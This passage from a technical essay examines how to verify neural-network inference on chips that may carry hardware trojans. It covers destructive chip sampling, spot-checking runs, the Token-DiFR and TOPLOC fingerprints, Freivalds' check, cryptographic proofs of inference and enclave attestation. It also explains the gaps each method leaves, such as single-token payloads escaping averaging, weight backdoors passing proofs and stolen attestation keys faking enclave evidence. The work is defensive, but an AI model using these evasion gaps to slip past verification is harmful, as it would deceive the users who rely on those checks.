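Technicians have to mill or etch away the material covering the transistors to photograph them, which destroys the chip. Dorschel and colleagues note that X-rays can image an intact chip in enough detail only if they come from a particle accelerator, while infrared light shows less detail. The chips inspected most thoroughly are therefore never the ones that run the model.

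The conclusions an inspector can draw about the uninspected chips depend on how many chips the attacker altered. The table is calculated for a random sample from a shipment of 10,000 chips, on the assumption that the microscope always reveals the trojan.

| Infected chips in the shipment | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1 |
| 100 | About 290 |
| 10 | About 2,590 |
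| 1 | 9,500 |

If a foundry alters the masks, the stencils used to print the circuit, every chip made with them contains the trojan, so destructively inspecting one chip can expose the attack. Sampling offers almost no protection if someone slips a few infected chips into one customer's shipment. A robustness certificate applies to that customer's machine only if its chip matches the ones in the sample.

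Technicians can also measure the power and timing of the sampled chips before destroying them. If the images then match the layout, the measurements can serve as a trusted reference for the rest of the shipment. This answers Becker's question about where to get such a reference, but comparing the other chips against it would still miss a circuit as small as A2.

An untampered chip can also end up on a tampered circuit board. IHP, a German research institute, describes tests it ran for the country's cybersecurity agency in *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024). The researchers hid extra chips under coils and capacitors on a laptop's main board, where the many metal layers made them hard to notice even with X-rays. Solder points and extra tracks can reveal such chips, but the chips were almost invisible when attached by a different method.

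## Checking the computation instead of trusting the chip

A user who can't be sure that a chip matches its design can still check the chip's answers. A certificate for a photograph of a stop sign requires the machine to compute f correctly on that photograph, regardless of what else the chip contains. Several methods check each run separately, either by repeating the calculation or by verifying it with much less work than repeating it would take.

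### Repeating a sample of runs

The owner can repeat a random sample of real runs on a second machine and compare the answers. If the attacker alters 1 per cent of all runs, repeating 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of including an altered one, by the same formula as for rare triggers.

A targeted attack may need only a few wrong answers. The chance of catching it then depends on the share of all runs that the owner repeats:

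| Share of runs repeated | 1 altered run | 10 altered runs | 100 altered runs | 1,000 altered runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If the owner repeats a random 1 per cent of runs to check them, an attacker who needs only one misread stop sign will escape detection 99 times out of 100. Even if the owner does repeat the run with the misread sign, the car may already have driven through the junction.

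The machine must not be able to predict which runs the owner will repeat. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a language model using untrusted computers, checked their work at random, paid for valid batches and penalised invalid ones. Checking was up to 100 times faster than the original work because a language model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. Penalties can deter a dishonest operator, but they have no effect on a trojan that a foundry hid in an honest operator's chips.

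Comparing outputs with a second machine whose chip came from a different foundry would expose HAMLOCK's circuit, but not a trojan that both machines received from the same infected compiler. It also wouldn't expose a backdoor that lies entirely in the weights, because both machines would give the same wrong answer.

If two machines disagree, the owner can find out which one is wrong without repeating the whole calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for neural networks. The machines first compare their results halfway through. If these agree, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Each further comparison halves the remaining stretch, so 30 comparisons are enough to find the first disagreement among a billion steps. A referee then recalculates that one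 step. The method works only if at least one machine is honest and honest machines produce results that are identical bit for bit.

### How much difference to allow

Two machines from different supply chains are likely to use different number formats or add numbers in a different order, so their answers may differ even if neither has been tampered with. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a language model was set to pick the highest-scoring token every time, yet produced 80 different texts when given the same prompt 1,000 times.

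Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for such differences. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, by adding noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same random seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always choose the same token, as they did more than 98 per cent of the time in the experiments. When their choices differ, the checker compares its totals for the two tokens. If its own token has a total of 9.1 and the provider's has 9.0, rounding could explain the gap, but a total of 3.0 for the provider's token would be suspicious.

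The checker averages these gaps over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues needed at most 300 tokens to recognise a model with weights cut to 4 bits almost perfectly, but thousands to recognise subtler changes. For one model, an honest alternative program differed from the reference about as much as a deliberately degraded version did, so the researchers left it out of their main comparison.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks the network's internal values instead. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The checker processes the same text and accepts the fingerprint if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the remaining digits are close enough. Honest runs across different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents, while runs with instructions secretly added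 to the prompt had at least 67. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues expect small changes to a model or prompt to be harder to detect.

Both methods target providers who substitute a cheaper model or change its settings, so their results are weaker evidence about trojans. Suppose a payload raises one token's final score, as HAMLOCK's does for an image class. TOPLOC should miss it because the change comes after the last hidden layer, so the checker would process the altered text and compute matching internal values. Token-DiFR would measure a large gap at that token, but the method caps extreme values and averages over thousands of tokens, so one gap has little effect. To catch this payload, the checker would also have to look at individual large gaps. Neither study tested a trojan or a certified model.

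The owner can avoid the tolerance by reproducing the first machine's arithmetic exactly. Cankaya's emulator, for example, predicts a GPU's output bit for bit on an ordinary processor, which may come from a different supply chain. In either case, the owner has to trust the second machine, its software and its copy of the weights.

### Freivalds' check

Most of a network's work consists of multiplying matrices. A method named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds can check a product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose a chip is given matrices A and B and returns C, which should equal AB. The checker:

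1. draws a random vector r, in which every entry is 0 or 1 with equal probability;
2. calculates Br, and then A(Br);
3. calculates Cr and compares the two results.

If C is correct, they always match. Here is an example with one wrong entry:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| B | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Correct product AB | 11, 4 | 5, 2 |
| The chip's answer C | 11, 4 | 5, 3 |

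With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (4, 2) and Cr is (4, 3), which exposes the error. With r = (1, 1), the results are (15, 7) and (15, 8). The other two vectors, (0, 0) and (1, 0), do not expose the error because they multiply the wrong entry by zero.

The chance of missing an error is at most 1/2 for matrices of any size. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has at least one nonzero entry. If that entry is in row i and column j, changing the jth entry of r from 0 to 1 while keeping the others fixed changes the ith entry of Dr, so at most one of the two choices can make the ith entry of Dr zero. After k rounds with fresh vectors, the chance of missing the error is at most 1/2^k, or about one in a million for 20 rounds.

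For n = 10,000, the schoolbook product takes about 2n³ = 2 × 10^12 additions and multiplications. One round of the check uses three matrix-vector products of about 2n² operations each. Twenty rounds take 20 × 6 × 10^8 = 1.2 × 10^10 operations, about 170 times fewer than the product.

The chip must not have access to r before it returns C. If it had r = (1, 1) in advance, it could return 6 and 1 in the second row instead of 5 and 2, and both results would be (15, 7). *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore fixes the claimed product before drawing the secret vector.

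The check also needs exact arithmetic. In floating point, A(Br) and Cr can round differently even if the chip works correctly, so the checker would have to accept small discrepancies. The proof that each round catches at least half of all errors would then not cover errors small enough to pass. With n = 10,000, each number in Cr is the sum of about 5,000 entries of C, and an error in one entry could be smaller than the rounding error in that sum.

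Whole numbers avoid this problem. Cryptographers usually work with remainders after division by a large prime q and draw the entries of r from all q possible values. *Maverick* (2026) puts the chance of missing an error at no more than 1/q per round. With a prime of about 2 billion, one round is enough for most purposes.

*Maverick* also notes that the check saves no work when a matrix multiplies a single vector, as when a language model writes one token for one user. *Slalom* (2018) saves work even in this case because the weights W stay the same, so the checker can draw a secret vector s and calculate t = Ws in advance. For each input x, the chip returns y, which should equal xW, and the checker only has to compare x·t with y·s. With a 10,000-by-10,000 weight matrix, this takes about 40,000 operations instead of 200 million. If the checker reuses s, the chance of missing an error grows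 at most in proportion to the number of checks.

This would catch Warnecke and colleagues' trojan, because the checker calculated t from the original weights and the chip used replacements. The checker has to do the steps between the matrix products itself. Its owner must trust its processor and its copy of the weights, and must also trust that its random numbers stay secret. Error-correcting memory can help protect the copy of the weights.

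### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets someone check a whole calculation without repeating it or having the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed network produced it. *State of the Art Report* (2023) treats checking a chip that may contain a trojan as one case of the more general problem of checking a calculation.

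Many of these systems use the sumcheck protocol, in which a verifier checks a long sum by asking about random points. Suppose a prover claims that

g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 1

adds up to 8 over the four combinations of x and y that use only 0 and 1. The verifier could add 1 + 1 + 2 + 4, but a real sum may have billions of terms. Instead:

1. The prover adds up over y only and sends the resulting formula, 4x + 2.
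2. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 6, add up to 8. It then picks a random x, such as 5, for which the formula gives 22.
3. The prover sends g(5, y) = 10y + 6.
4. The verifier checks that the values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 6 and 16, add up to 22. It then picks a random y, such as 3, for which the formula gives 36.
5. The verifier calculates g(5, 3) itself and gets 36.

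A prover who claimed 9 would have to send a false formula in the first step. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so the false formula will almost certainly give a wrong value at a random x, and the prover then has to defend that value in the next round. A sum of 2^30 terms takes only 30 rounds.

These proofs also work with remainders after division by a prime, so a prover could swap one number for another that has the same remainder. With the prime 7, for example, it could replace the small classifier's score of 12 with 5. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and proves that no intermediate total is large enough for this to happen. Under standard assumptions, a false proof has about a 1 in 10^31 chance of passing per attempt. The hardware that makes the proof doesn't need to be trusted, because a trojan in it can prevent a valid proof but can't make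 a wrong answer pass.

The overhead of checking a computation has fallen quickly. *SafetyNets* (2017) handled only restricted networks for tasks such as recognising digits and speech. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, and Solberg published Sable. The FlashProve figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and those for VerInf, an earlier system, come from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The figures for zkLLM and for Attestable, a company that hasn't published its code, come from Xia, Xu and Wang's *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026).

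| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 0.02 | – |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 | 5–8 MB |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 | 19 MB |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 44 | 141 MB |

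The comparison is rough because the systems differ in text length and in what they prove. FlashProve also benefits from a model that uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Some older estimates are far too pessimistic. Ong and colleagues counted a separate proof for every token, so they calculated that zkLLM would need weeks to prove a 2,000-token reply. But Xia and colleagues' figure of 803 seconds covers a whole text of 2,048 tokens.

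Proving is still much slower than running the model. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its own version of the model. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with FlashProve and 19 seconds or more with Sable. These delays are acceptable for an audit but not for a car approaching a stop sign, although a road-sign classifier is far smaller than these models.

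The provider also has to run a whole-number version of the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chooses the same next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's researchers scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point models, and none matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. Song (2026) is trying to prove ordinary floating-point inference in *FlashProve-Next*, but one proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time.

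A proof may also cover less than a user expects. By default, FlashProve proves one token per request, and it doesn't check random sampling. Sable proves the whole reply, including the sampling and where the reply ends.

Proving only part of the calculation takes less computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen layers and includes one run on a model with 70 billion parameters. If such a system proved a tenth of the layers, it would catch a payload in a single layer about one time in ten. Anchuri and colleagues reduce proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking random paths from the output back to the input, with one neuron per layer.

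Checking random paths works well when someone has swapped the whole model, because most of the internal values are then wrong. A trojan can be much harder to detect this way. Clements and Lao's trojan alters only two of the 5,880 neurons in a layer. If paths passed through all the neurons in that layer equally often, the owner would have to check about 8,800 paths for a 95 per cent chance of passing through at least one of the altered neurons.

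Users of a full proof must trust the verifier, the mathematics and the commitment. Anyone can recalculate Sable's commitment from a public copy of the weights. If the weights are secret, outsiders can't do this, so they can't tell whether the committed network is the one that received the certificate. A backdoor already in the weights before the commitment will pass every check.

### Enclaves and signed reports

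Secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, are faster than cryptographic proofs, but users have to trust the chip. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory and is supposed to keep out even the machine's operator. A remote user can ask for evidence of what is running there, a process called remote attestation:

1. The processor computes a hash of the software as it loads.
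2. It signs the hash with a secret key tied to that chip.
3. The user checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with the expected one.

If the key is still secret, the signed report shows that a genuine chip loaded the expected software, but no signature can show whether the chip then multiplies correctly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers users who distrust the designer as well as the factory. They would have to check that the chip matches its design and that the design has no backdoor. They would also have to stop the designer from misusing its usual authority to sign updates to the chip's low-level software.

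Three physical attacks in 2025 showed that even the signature can be unreliable. The first two, Battering RAM and Wiretap, worked only on machines with DDR4 memory, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The third, TEE.fail, worked on newer DDR5 machines and defeated protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The attacker places a small device between a memory module and the motherboard and needs control of the operating system.

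The device costs less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers recovered secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that the manufacturer's system still classed as trusted. They also used such keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection, so an attacker could run an AI model outside any enclave and still present valid evidence that it was inside one.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix, because AMD's protection does not cover physical attacks. Schneier on Security replied that enclaves are supposed to protect against exactly that kind of access. AMD had documented the limit, but it excludes the attacker who matters most to cloud customers, the operator, who controls both the machine and its operating system. Enclaves still hinder attacks by other tenants and remote intruders, but a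 signed report from an affected machine is now weak evidence if the operator may be dishonest.

### What correct computation restores

A valid proof of inference shows that the machine computed f on one input. The robustness argument assumes this, and a hardware attack makes the assumption false. If the small classifier's chip returns 12 for (3, 2) with a valid proof, then 12 is the output of the function that has a certified radius of 2.4. The chip can't produce a valid proof if it returns −12 for that input.

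This holds only for checked runs, and only if the certificate and the proof cover the same function. The whole-number version of a network therefore needs its own certificate. The user must also check the certificate, in case someone corrupted the certifier.

A proof for randomised smoothing must cover the noise as well as the network. The system could calculate the noise from a seed that the user supplies and prove that calculation, as Sable does when it chooses tokens at random. Predictable noise does little damage to a smoothing certificate, so it matters little if others know the seed. Freivalds' check would also suit smoothing, because the network can process the many noisy copies of an input together as one large matrix. Nobody appears to have combined these methods with smoothing.

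Checking private training is different because the noise must stay secret. Xia and colleagues list VeriDP, a system that proves each training step clipped the gradients and added the declared noise. This would expose a chip that halved the noise or skipped the clipping. Proofs took 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example for models with up to 11.2 million parameters. At those rates, proving one pass through 60,000 examples would take about six hours to six days.

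Such a proof can show that the noise was computed correctly from a particular seed, but it is still valid if an attacker also knows the seed and can subtract the noise. Secrecy depends on who has a copy of the seed, which can't be determined from any equation relating the training data, the noise and the finished model.

A badly chosen proof could weaken privacy. Sable's proofs reveal some information about the values in the calculation, and Solberg warns that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. A proof of private training has to be zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing except that the claim is true. FlashProve's proofs have this property, but Infobae reports that Anthropic warned that the time taken to make a proof could still leak information about the weights.

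### The checker also runs on hardware

Every check ends with a machine that accepts or rejects the result, and that machine could contain a trojan too. Its payload could be tiny, because it only has to turn one "reject" into "accept". An attacker who writes the proof could also hide a trigger in it, and a 141 MB proof has plenty of room for one. A third machine could check the second, but it could also contain a trojan.

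The usual reply is that the checker can be much simpler than the machine it checks:

| Method | Work for the checker | Can the owner choose an older or simpler chip for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating runs | As much as the original run, or less for a finished text | Yes, but it may be too slow to check many runs |
| Freivalds' check | About 170 times less in the example with 20 rounds | Yes |
| Cryptographic proof | Seconds on an ordinary processor | Yes |
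| Enclave | Checking one signature | Only for the signature; the enclave itself must be trusted |

In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) built a system in which a fast chip from an untrusted factory does the calculation and sends a proof of each result to a slower chip from a trusted factory, which checks it. Making the proofs adds a lot of work, so the pair is useful only if it outperforms running the calculation directly on the slow chip. They found that the pair was at least as fast for some real computations.

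An older chip is also easier to inspect, as the Bochum experiment suggests. Old chips can still contain hidden circuits, but an inspector is more likely to find one in a small, old checker than in a modern accelerator.

Owners can duplicate a checker too, by running it on machines from unrelated suppliers, as with the small Metamath checker. *A Touch of Evil* (2017) applies a related idea to cryptographic hardware, building it from components that nobody has to trust individually. Someone can also check a stored proof years later on a machine that didn't exist when the attacker planned the attack. Duplication protects Freivalds' check less if all the checkers get their secret vector from the same generator.

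The checkers can also share a software bug. Ten processors running the same faulty verifier would all accept the same false proof, so the checkers need to differ in software as well as hardware. FlashProve has two verifiers, one written in C++ for speed and one in the proof language Lean. Both gave the same result on every test proof, but Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system.
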